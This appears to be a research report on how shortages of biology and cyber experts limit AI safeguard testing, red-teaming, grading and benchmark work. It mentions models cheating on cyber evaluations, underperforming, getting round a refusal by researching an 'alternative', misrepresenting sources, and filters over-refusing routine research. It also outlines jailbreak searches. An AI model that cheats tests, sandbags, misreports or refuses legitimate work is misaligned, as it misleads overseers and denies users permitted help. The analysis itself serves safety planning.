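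Comparing companies gives weaker evidence than comparing domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, months before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have more biologists and jailbreak specialists because they cared more, which would make it hard to separate effort from access to experts. Comparing domains within Grok and within Gemini avoids both problems, and the results mostly suggest a difference in priorities.

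### Filters that miss threats and block research

*BioSecBench-Refusal*, published in July 2026, found a problem that looks more like a lack of expertise. The paper's routine tasks are full of alarming words, while its dangerous ones look harmless until someone examines the data. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, which refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the dangerous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, which is worse than blocking requests at random.

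The companies' filters, which act before the model examines the data, caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4 percent. Systems that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to vocabulary. The tasks were designed to be difficult for such filters, and ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer mistakes of both kinds. Two biotech companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, led the work, and both have an interest in reducing false alarms.

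More expert labeling would probably reduce the false alarms. Biologists could label thousands of harmless requests that mention toxins or immune evasion, and engineers could retrain the filter on them. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards suggests that a developer can make large improvements within a few months.

Expert labeling helps much less with threats hidden in attached files if the filter reads only the text of the request. Suppose two users write the same sentence asking for help producing a protein, but one attaches the sequence of a harmless enzyme and the other attaches the sequence of a toxin. The filter gives both requests the same score, no matter how many sentences experts have labeled. Distinguishing them requires software that opens the file and works out what the protein does, which takes engineering and computing time. Experts would still have to write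 realistic test cases.

Letting models reason about the data helped only slightly in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the dangerous tasks when asked to judge whether each was acceptable, compared with 13 percent when asked to do them. The filters stopped so many attempts that few were left to measure.

Even with perfect detection, the developer would still have to decide how much legitimate research it is willing to block. Experts can estimate the risk of answering a question about a toxin, but they can't decide how much inconvenience to vaccine researchers that risk justifies. If a release is waiting for that decision, hiring more experts won't speed it up.

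### Is the US testing center short of applicants?

The center could be small because it can't find suitable people or because it lacks the money to hire them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. At that rate, the center's regular $10 million budget pays for 28 or 29 people. That is close to the estimate of 30 staff, so the budget alone is enough to explain the center's size.

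The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI, as the center was called at the time, would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million for all of them. The president's request for 2027 is $27 million. The institute expects CAISI to work with the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy on biological and nuclear tests. Those departments have relevant expertise, so some of the biologists CAISI lacks may already work for the government. The institute also reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release, a problem that hiring wouldn't solve.

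The rapid turnover of directors also had little to do with a lack of candidates. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), the administration's first choice was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, so at least one person from a leading developer was available. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that no statute authorizes the center, which makes the center easier for an administration to reorganize.

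Pay is also an obstacle, but how much it matters depends on the field. The America First Policy Institute puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, far below what AI companies pay their engineers. The gap is smaller for biologists, since the salary range OpenAI advertised for a biosafety red-teaming specialist started well below engineers' pay, though equity comes on top.

Plenty of people seem willing to work for the government, though neither source cited here shows that many of them know virology. New India Abroad's *Trump's AI hiring campaign draws interest from 25,000 hopefuls* reports that 25,000 people expressed interest in a federal program with 1,000 places, but Reuters couldn't verify that number and the jobs were general technology posts. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* attributes the loss of willing candidates to rigid job categories,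 obscure advertisements, low pay and slow clearances.

The best argument for a real shortage comes from the Institute for Law and AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which concludes that the government has too few AI security specialists to handle a crisis and can't bring in outsiders quickly because hiring normally takes months. Both conclusions may be true, but a lack of money and authority would limit the testing center first. If Congress funds the new posts and the Chem/Bio team still can't fill them after six months at competitive pay, a shortage of people will be much more plausible.

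### Where the shortage is real

A shortage of experts is most likely to be the cause of a delay in the last weeks before a release. Red-teaming and retesting need particular people at short notice, often while rivals are preparing their own launches, and a company can't train a virologist in a month. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed software flaws shows that human review can limit a large project even when the company has money and help from six outside firms. A shortage may also lead companies to test less thoroughly, which outsiders rarely see.

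There are also reasons to doubt that a shortage of experts causes delays. No developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed a launch because it couldn't find a biologist or an exploit writer. The domain with the scarcest experts has some of the strongest safeguards, while companies have left known weaknesses open in other domains. Low priority is a simpler explanation for those failures than a lack of experts. The arguments on each side mostly concern different tasks, so whether a shortage causes delays depends on the task.

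| Task | Expert shortage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing software flaws found by AI | Shown | Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, though this work only competes with safeguards for staff |
| Biology red-teaming, grading and retesting | Likely | Few people, short notice and overlapping launches, but no published waiting times |
| Government testing before release | Likely | UK AISI ran short of time on GPT-6 Astra, possibly for other reasons |
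| Cyber tests on hardened targets | Likely | Perhaps 24 of the best exploit writers are available |
| Cyber tests on existing benchmarks | Unsupported | Software does most of the grading |
| Threat modeling | Unsupported | Ten experts can produce a model that lasts for years |
| Sorting borderline chemistry requests | Unsupported | Experts disagree, but nobody has reported waiting for a chemist |
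| Stopping known kinds of jailbreak | Unsupported | Other developers already use the defenses |

Developers could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing the dates when they requested each outside test, when the model was ready, and when the testers began and finished. If the model was ready but the testers were too busy to begin for another three weeks, that would be direct evidence of a shortage.

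## Handing expert work to AI and automated tests

When a shortage of experts delays a release, a developer can try to reduce the amount of expert time it needs. AI models can already do part of each of the seven tasks that call for experts. They are good at producing examples in bulk and applying written criteria, but much less reliable at deciding what the criteria should be. How much expert time they save depends on how repetitive the task is and how long it takes to check their work.

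### Training classifiers on AI-written examples

A classifier needs thousands of labeled conversations, far more than a few biologists could write. For Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a language model writes them from a short set of plain-language rules. Experts describe in these rules which kinds of requests to block and which similar-looking kinds to allow. Engineers have the model write conversations to fit each rule, so every example is already labeled. The model can also rephrase the examples, translate them or disguise them as known jailbreaks do, so that the classifier learns more than a few stock phrases. The engineers train the classifier on most of the examples and test it on the rest, adding harmless conversations to count false alarms.

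If experts write 40 rules and a model generates 500 examples for each, labeling all 20,000 by hand would take about 670 expert-hours at two minutes per example. Checking ten per rule would take about 13 hours. Those ten would almost certainly reveal the problem if the model got half the examples for a rule wrong, but if it got 5 percent wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten would look fine. Experts should therefore read more examples for the rules where harmless and dangerous requests are hardest to tell apart.

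The method also leaves out any danger the experts forgot, because the model generates examples only from their rules. The test examples come from the same rules, so the omission doesn't lower the classifier's score. The test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier had the same weakness. A fairer test would use a few hundred examples from experts who haven't seen the rules.

### Grading answers against an expert's rubric

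An AI grader works from a list of criteria for each question. For its World Class Biology test, SecureBio lists points that a good answer must contain and errors that it must avoid. An AI can grade red-team results the same way. The grader receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and judges each criterion separately. Ordinary software then adds up the points. If the grader also has to quote the passage that each decision is based on, an expert can settle a disputed score without rereading the whole answer.

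To find out whether an AI grader is good enough, experts score a sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but this can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose experts find 50 dangerous answers in 1,000, and the grader catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 others. It agrees with the experts on 97 percent of the answers but misses 40 percent of the dangerous ones.

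Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides had assigned the same numbers of each label at random. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.914, so kappa is about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For a safeguard, the miss rate still matters more than kappa. FAR.AI's graders, for instance, missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks.

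Measuring a miss rate requires many dangerous answers. Even with 60 dangerous answers and a true miss rate of one third, the estimate could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. If only 5 percent of answers are dangerous, an expert has to read 1,200 to find 60, which takes 100 hours at five minutes each. Drawing the sample from an unprotected model, where perhaps half the answers are dangerous, cuts that to ten hours.

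Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can match them. Anthropic asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them develop a catastrophic scenario. Two chemists found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No grader could agree with all three, so a developer should measure how often its experts agree before concluding that the grader is inaccurate.

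### How models score against virologists

The best-known comparison of models with specialists is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, who averaged nearly six years of research, contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

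To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the areas they had named as their specialties. They averaged 22.1 percent.

| Who took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
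| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | About 61% | SecureBio |

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the test. Differences of a few points between models mean little, since Claude Opus 5 scored 55 percent with one version of Anthropic's setup and 59 percent with another. The gap between models and experts is much too large to be explained by differences in setup, and it doesn't depend on the test's images. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions.

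The experts' low score makes them look less accurate than they were, because SecureBio's multiple-response format counts an answer as correct only if it includes every correct statement. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75 percent of the time, independently, gets all five right only 24 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, a score of 61 percent corresponds to judging about 91 percent of individual statements correctly.

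SecureBio's second explanation is that models may be better than any one person at identifying the expert consensus, because they have learned from papers, forums and patents across the whole field. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and individuals often depart from that consensus.

A model like that is useful for checking whether a laboratory procedure makes sense, but that doesn't mean it can judge danger. VCT measures troubleshooting skill and leaves out some material that SecureBio considered too hazardous. Even the best model still gets about four in ten questions wrong.

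### Mixed results on laboratory troubleshooting

Results on other tests of practical knowledge are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra easily beat the expert threshold on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. But GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8 percent on ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory procedures, below the expert baseline of 54 percent.

Written questions also simplify the problem, because someone has already chosen the relevant photograph and described what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks built on raw data, because charts and images selected for scientific papers may be less ambiguous than everyday results.

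Help from a model doesn't necessarily lead to a working experiment, either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help could have reduced the chance of success. The models tested are now more than a year old, and novices may have failed at steps where an expert would have known what to ask.

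Results are better when experts use the AI, but still incomplete. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help, but that experts still had to make up for its limited judgment.

### Does tacit knowledge matter?

In July 2026, as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe argued in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that tacit knowledge matters less than many believe. Many biologists doubt that AI can replace them, because part of what they know is manual skill or intuition that nobody can write down. Donoughe reported that scientists, when studied carefully, tend to overestimate their own abilities, how far they agree on supposedly settled questions, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.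 A model can learn whatever people manage to write down, and it can surpass experts more easily if they are less capable than they think. He thinks the field should prepare for AI to do nearly all of scientists' thinking, though he doesn't consider that certain.

One laboratory result supports him. In the same post, his colleague Ben Mueller reports that a robot assembled DNA by following a protocol written by an AI model, without a skilled person doing the lab work.

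In an exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If the same held for safeguard work, a developer could draw on general microbiologists, who are perhaps ten times as numerous as those with adversarial experience. But five teams is a very small sample, and the specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

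There are good reasons to doubt Donoughe's conclusion. A written test covers only what its writers could put into words, so high scores are little evidence that a model has the knowledge they couldn't. His point about consensus also weakens his case, because if experts agree less than they suppose, the answer keys behind the models' high scores are less trustworthy. And some knowledge, such as why past weapons programs failed, is missing from the training data because governments keep it secret, even if it would be easy to write down.

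A more practical objection is that recent models make errors their users can miss. Anthropic's red-teamers caught Mythos 5.1 making scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presenting guesses as figures, and sometimes misrepresenting what real papers had found. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. The next version was more productive but had a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that what teams did with Mythos 5.2 in a 16-hour exercise would have taken 15 working days without it. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

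Donoughe's argument is convincing for work such as checking a standard procedure, where a right answer exists and many people have written about it. It is much weaker for judging whether a whole plan would work, which is what red-team graders most need to know.

### Automated searches for jailbreaks

Software can also take over some of the jailbreak specialists' work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI uses automated attackers to test its cyber safeguards.

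This reduces the need for people to try one variation after another, which is a large part of the job. Specialists still have to set up the search and think of attacks outside its range. Their judgment made a large difference in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, where 77 percent of the attacks a red-teamer picked for Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of those picked at random. A guided search should do better than random choice, so the human advantage over UK AISI's software is probably smaller than that gap.

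Automation can also shift the shortage to the virologists. In the earlier example of paired work, replacing the jailbreak specialists with software would shorten the job only from 12 weeks to ten, because the virologists can give just 180 hours a week. The software may also find far more jailbreaks than people did. Suppose it produces 40 candidates a week, and three virologists each read the same 20 answers per candidate, at five minutes per answer. The reading would take 200 hours a week, which is more time than the virologists have. A developer that automates the attacks therefore needs to automate most of the grading too, or test only a sample of the candidates.

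Criminals can also automate the search for ways around a safeguard. A safeguard that held up for a week against human testers may need to survive many thousands of automated attempts, so developers could need more testing and save fewer hours than they expected.

### How much time automation saves

The table gives a rough judgment of how far AI can take over each task today.

| Task | What AI does well enough | What still needs an expert |
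|---|---|---|
| Modeling the threat | Reviewing literature, drafting scenarios | Choosing which threats matter, supplying what isn't published |
| Deciding what to refuse | Applying a written rule to clear cases | Writing the rules, settling borderline cases |
| Labeling examples | Nearly all of the writing | Checking samples |
| Writing capability tests | Drafts and variations | Questions that models can't already answer |
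| Red-teaming | Searching for variations on known attacks | New kinds of attack, long exploratory conversations |
| Judging answers | Scoring against a rubric | Writing the rubric, reading surprising answers |
| Retesting after a fix | Repeating earlier attacks | Interpreting changes in behavior |

The work that experts still have to do limits how much AI can help. Suppose AI takes over 80 percent of the 1,800 expert-hours in the earlier red-teaming example, at no cost. Experts still have to do the other 360 hours, so their workload shrinks to a fifth, and a faster or cheaper AI can't reduce it further. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

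In practice, experts also have to check what the AI did. If $H$ is the original number of hours, $a$ is the share that AI takes over and $c$ is the checking time as a share of the hours it replaced, the experts' remaining work is

$$H' = H\,(1 - a + ac)$$

| Checking time, as a share of the hours replaced | Expert-hours left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 5 times |
| 10% | 504 | 3.6 times |
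| 25% | 720 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 1,080 | 1.7 times |

Reducing the time experts spend checking automated work can save more hours than automating more of the work. If 80 percent of the work is automated and experts still spend 720 hours on it, raising the automated share to 90 percent reduces their time to 585 hours, while halving the checking time instead reduces it to 540.

The time to release falls proportionally less than the expert hours do. The 12 experts in the example could finish 504 hours of work in under three weeks, but a developer working alone still needs five weeks, the minimum for three rounds and two fixes, down from 12. Three developers sharing the same experts gain more. If the experts rotate among them and spend a week on each of the nine rounds, the last developer finishes in week nine instead of week 30.

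### Where automated checks fail

An AI grader may not notice a mistake that it would make itself. If two graders each miss 20 percent of dangerous answers for unrelated reasons, only 4 percent of those answers will get past both. If the graders learned the same misconception from the same papers, the full 20 percent will get past both, and their agreement will look reassuring. A grader from a different company helps, but companies' training data overlaps heavily. SecureBio found a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. Either the experts were wrong or the models shared an error, and polling more models won't show which.

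Fixed scoring software can also misjudge answers. Anthropic plans to drop a test of evading DNA-order screening because the test's automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't.

Safety training can also interfere with safety tests. On SecureBio's test about especially worrying human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. A model that refuses to answer such questions may also refuse to write or grade them, and the cases it skips are probably the most dangerous. Developers can use a version without refusals, but outside testers have to ask for one. Even with its harmlessness safeguards removed, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks.

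A refusal can mislead an AI grader as well as a hurried human one. On one part of a protein-design test, GPT-5.5 gave a refusal in every run, but then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

Once models know more than the experts, nobody can write a reliable answer key. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, so that the experiments provide the answers. OpenAI already does this with Bio-Probe, its test built on unpublished results. Turner describes another OpenAI test, EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents a prediction method and software compares the predictions with results the model hasn't seen. Donoughe accepts that checking predictions won't work for new ideas or for judgment, whose value may take years to become clear. It also can't test a complete weapon plan, since nobody can carry one out to see whether the model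 was right.

New threats are hard to test for automatically because there are no examples to learn from. Experts can sometimes recognize things that no rubric mentions. When SecureBio's biologists questioned GPT-5.5 by hand, it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. A grader trained on published papers could not have detected the match. A developer that automates most of its testing should keep some expert-hours for open-ended exploration, even when the automated scores look fine.

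### Why cyber work is easier to automate

Cyber testers avoid many of these problems because they can check a model's work by running it, as with ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring a similar improvement in biology would take a panel of readers.

Some successes are false, like the one in ExploitBench that relied on a memorized flaw. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But reviewers only need to check the runs that passed to find false successes. Checking Irregular's 86 passing runs would take 86 hours at an hour each, and another AI model could screen them first.

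Suppose AI can take over 90 percent of a cyber job, and checking its work takes 5 percent of the hours replaced. For a biology job, suppose the figures are 60 percent and 25 percent. An 1,800-hour job then shrinks to 261 hours in cyber and 990 in biology. These percentages are guesses, but automation probably saves less time in biology than in cyber. That is a problem for planners because biology has fewer people who can do the work, about 150 compared with perhaps 480 in cyber.

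## Sharing expert work and training more people

Developers can also save expert time by sharing their work rather than repeating one another's. This mostly saves time in the months before a model exists. To get more expert hours in the last weeks before a release, developers need more experts, or more time from the ones they have.

### What developers can reuse

A threat model describes attackers, so it applies to any company's AI model. Companies can also share harm categories, test questions and rubrics, although each company has to adapt them to its own policy. Red-teaming results for a complete system don't apply to other companies' systems, because each company has different classifiers, monitoring and product settings. For example, UK AISI found configuration gaps in OpenAI's product, but this didn't show whether Google's product had similar gaps.

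Software can quickly replay one company's known jailbreaks against another's safeguards, but blocking old attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards will block new ones.

Shared tests also need repeating, even on the same model, because results can become outdated within months. Marshall and colleagues ran *BioTIER* on four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent.

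Suppose three developers prepare safeguards at the same time, and each needs the 1,800 hours of red-teaming from the earlier example plus 1,200 hours of reusable work. The split of those 1,200 hours is an assumption.

| Work | One developer | Three working separately | Three sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Harm categories and borderline cases | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| Test questions | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
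| Rubrics | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Fitting shared material to each company's policy | – | – | 300 |
| Red-teaming, grading and retests | 1,800 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Total expert-hours | 3,000 | 9,000 | 6,900 |

In general, the shared total is

$$H = S + n(A + K)$$

where $S$ is the reusable work, $n$ the number of developers, $A$ the hours each spends adapting it and $K$ the hours of work specific to its system.

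Sharing saves 23 percent of the hours here, but it doesn't shorten the final queue, because the 12 experts still need 30 weeks for 5,400 hours of red-teaming. Sharing saves a larger percentage when AI takes over much of the grading. If automation cuts each developer's red-teaming to 504 hours, as in the earlier example with 10 percent checking time, the three developers need 5,112 hours working separately and 3,012 with sharing, a saving of 41 percent.

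### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum drew on experts from its member companies and the wider biosecurity community for its taxonomy of biology safeguards, published in July 2025. The taxonomy covers the safeguards described earlier as well as outside defenses such as DNA-order screening, and it marks which options are still experimental. Anyone can use it as a checklist, but it saves experts little time because it doesn't rank the options.

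The Frontier Model Forum's private information exchange probably saves experts more work. Member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The participants supply the information themselves and may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning red-team exercises.

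Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks through its information exchange, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't count them or estimate the hours saved.

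Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google DeepMind had been part of the agreement for almost a year when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, isn't a member, so the exchange leaves out a company that could benefit greatly from it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

### Two shared tests

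SecureBio has published a description of *BioTIER* but shares the full question set only on request. The 15 specialists wrote the questions, and SecureBio developed the risk categories with groups including RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Several AI companies helped pay for the work but had no say in its content. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten developers and later on GPT-6 Astra.

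The test made unusually good use of expert time. Each of the 52 models answered 542 questions ten times, giving about 282,000 answers. If the developer's filter hadn't blocked an answer, three small AI models voted on whether it was a refusal. Sorting all the answers by hand would have taken about 4,700 hours at a minute each. However, the graders checked only whether a model gave the requested information, not whether it was correct or dangerous. The test also doesn't include jailbreaks or languages other than English, so a developer still needs its own red team.

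DualChem is an AI benchmark of ambiguous chemistry questions on which experts often disagree. The data company Scale AI built it with CAISSI, which chose the subject (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts curated 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. The roughly 30 models Scale has tested were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they recognized a possible harmful use.

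A safeguards team that has never hired a chemist could learn a lot from those expert ratings. But Scale has presented DualChem as a tool for governments, and there is no public sign that a developer has used it to prepare a release. The partnership dates from February 2025 and published its first test 20 months later, so a planner couldn't commission a similar test in time for a model due next month.

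### Keeping shared tests secret

A collection of dangerous questions can guide an attacker, and good answers to them are more dangerous than the questions alone. SecureBio therefore does not name the topic that models handled worst. Sharing less detail reduces this risk but makes the material less useful to the engineers who have to fix the problem.

Leaks can also make a test unreliable without helping an attacker. If *BioTIER* questions end up in a model's training data, the model may learn to refuse those questions and still answer similar ones. SecureBio has withheld some questions to detect this. If a model refused 90 percent of the shared questions but only 75 percent of 100 comparable withheld ones, the gap probably wouldn't be due to chance. Scale also keeps DualChem's data private.

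### One mistake in everyone's safeguards

Most of the 52 models answered every *BioTIER* question on one of the most dangerous topics. Ten developers had left the same gap, so developers working separately can still make the same mistakes. A shared test exposed this gap, but if SecureBio's specialists had also overlooked the topic, every company relying on *BioTIER* would have missed it.

Developers can reduce this risk by having separate teams draft their threat models before combining them. If each team has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a particular danger, the chance that three independent teams all miss it is 0.8 percent. Real teams read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so the improvement would be smaller. In the earlier example, two extra threat models take 400 hours, about 6 percent of the shared total, which seems reasonable.

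### What competition law allows

The Forum's exchange suggests that rivals can share jailbreaks and threat information under existing law, with careful controls. Coordinating schedules is legally riskier. If three developers took turns with the same experts, they would all finish sooner than if they shared the experts equally, but a court might see an agreement to wait as an agreement to hold back products.

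Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more on security. Companies can ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion, but an answer often takes months, which is too long when a release is weeks away.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would protect companies that share information or "assistance" to reduce risks including biological and cyber weapons. Assistance includes personnel, so one company could lend another a virologist. Companies that agreed to delay testing or a release would have to notify the Justice Department first. The protection excludes exchanges of price or cost information, so it may not cover companies that run a joint roster of experts and compare what they pay its members.

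Lawyers disagree about whether companies need such a law. The Just Security article, from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, points out that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't stop private lawsuits. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Scripps News, September 2026) reported one such suit. By contrast, Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. However, the Chamber had asked them about coordinated slowdowns, which are much harder to defend than sharing test questions.

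An independent tester such as SecureBio may avoid part of the problem by deciding which client to test first, so the clients don't have to make an agreement with one another.

### Bounties and the reviewing they create

A bounty program can find talented people recruiters would miss, because a hobbyist with no degree can submit a working jailbreak. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several jailbreaks. OpenAI vetted applicants, so the program was less open to unknown people than an ordinary software bounty.

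Anthropic's February 2025 challenge was open to anyone, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in about a week. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That works out to about $15 an hour, which is low because most participants earned nothing. The more recent bounty for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak.

Bounties bring in far more jailbreak specialists than biologists. Domain experts still have to write the questions and judge whether the answers are dangerous. Suppose participants submit 200 claims with ten answers each. If two experts read each answer, at five minutes per reading, the review takes about 333 hours, or nearly two weeks of work for the group of 12.

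Software can first replay each jailbreak and discard those that no longer work. An AI grader can then rank the rest, but it shouldn't reject any on its own. A grader that missed as many successful jailbreaks as FAR.AI's did would turn away people who had found real weaknesses, and they would have little reason to try again.

Developers can also reach experts they don't know by publishing their test methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, and that more detailed reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Those suggestions would mostly help with the next model.

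### Four ways to add 150 hours a week

To compare ways of adding people, suppose developers want another 150 hours a week from biologists, which would raise the estimated supply of 750 hours by a fifth. The times below are rough planning estimates.

| Route | People needed | Time to useful work | New experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time roster | 30 current experts giving ten hours a week instead of five | 2–6 weeks | None |
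| Secondment, a temporary loan from another employer | 4 or 5 current experts moving from five hours to full-time | 1–3 months | None |
| Retraining microbiologists | 30 people giving five hours | 3–6 months | 30 |
| Full-time fellowship | 4 fellows who stay in the field | 6–12 months | 4 |

Of these options, only a roster is likely to help with a release next month, and only if the developer has already finished the contracts and briefings. Secondments work best when the experts come from a university or a vaccine company, because borrowing them from UK AISI or SecureBio takes hours away from another safeguard test.

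Retraining could add the most people. Perhaps 1,500 microbiologists would be available if developers dropped the requirement for adversarial experience, so finding 30 trainees should be easy. Supervising them is harder, because at three expert-hours per trainee each week, as in the earlier example, they would take up 90 hours a week, or 12 percent of the current supply, until they finished.

Shared rubrics can reduce the burden on experts. A trainee can score answers that several experts have already graded, then study the disagreements before asking for help. Once trainees rarely miss a dangerous answer, a developer could let them grade routine answers and send the surprising cases to senior staff.

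How long cyber retraining takes depends on the task. Learning to write exploits takes a year or more, but a security engineer who already understands software flaws could probably learn to run test environments and check ordinary exploits within a few months.

Fellowships are a slower way to add experts, and they often have other aims. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security runs a year-long, part-time fellowship for emerging biosecurity leaders that has typically taken a few dozen people. It helps them build careers and contacts across the field but doesn't specifically train people to test AI models. If three graduates from a class of 30 moved into safeguard work, the fellowship would add three people a year.

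### Do new institutions add experts?

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses AI to strengthen defenses against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in company commitments. The company share is largely computing and model credits, along with model access and technical support, so it can't pay many salaries. The lab's first tasks are to detect threats early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and they don't include testing AI models' safeguards.

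The lab's effect on hiring can only be estimated, because the government hasn't announced how many people it will employ. If the £100 million lasts five years and half goes to staff who cost £150,000 a year each, the lab could employ about 67 people. If one in five could otherwise have tested safeguards, that is about 13 people, or 9 percent of the middle estimate of 150. The true share may be lower, since vaccine development and disease detection don't require experience in thinking like an attacker.

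The lab will also use some of the developers' staff. Google DeepMind's biosecurity experts will work with it on research, and Anthropic will provide dedicated technical support. Working on detection will leave those experts less time for safeguards. In the longer run, the lab could train biologists to work with advanced AI, and some of them may later move to a developer or UK AISI.

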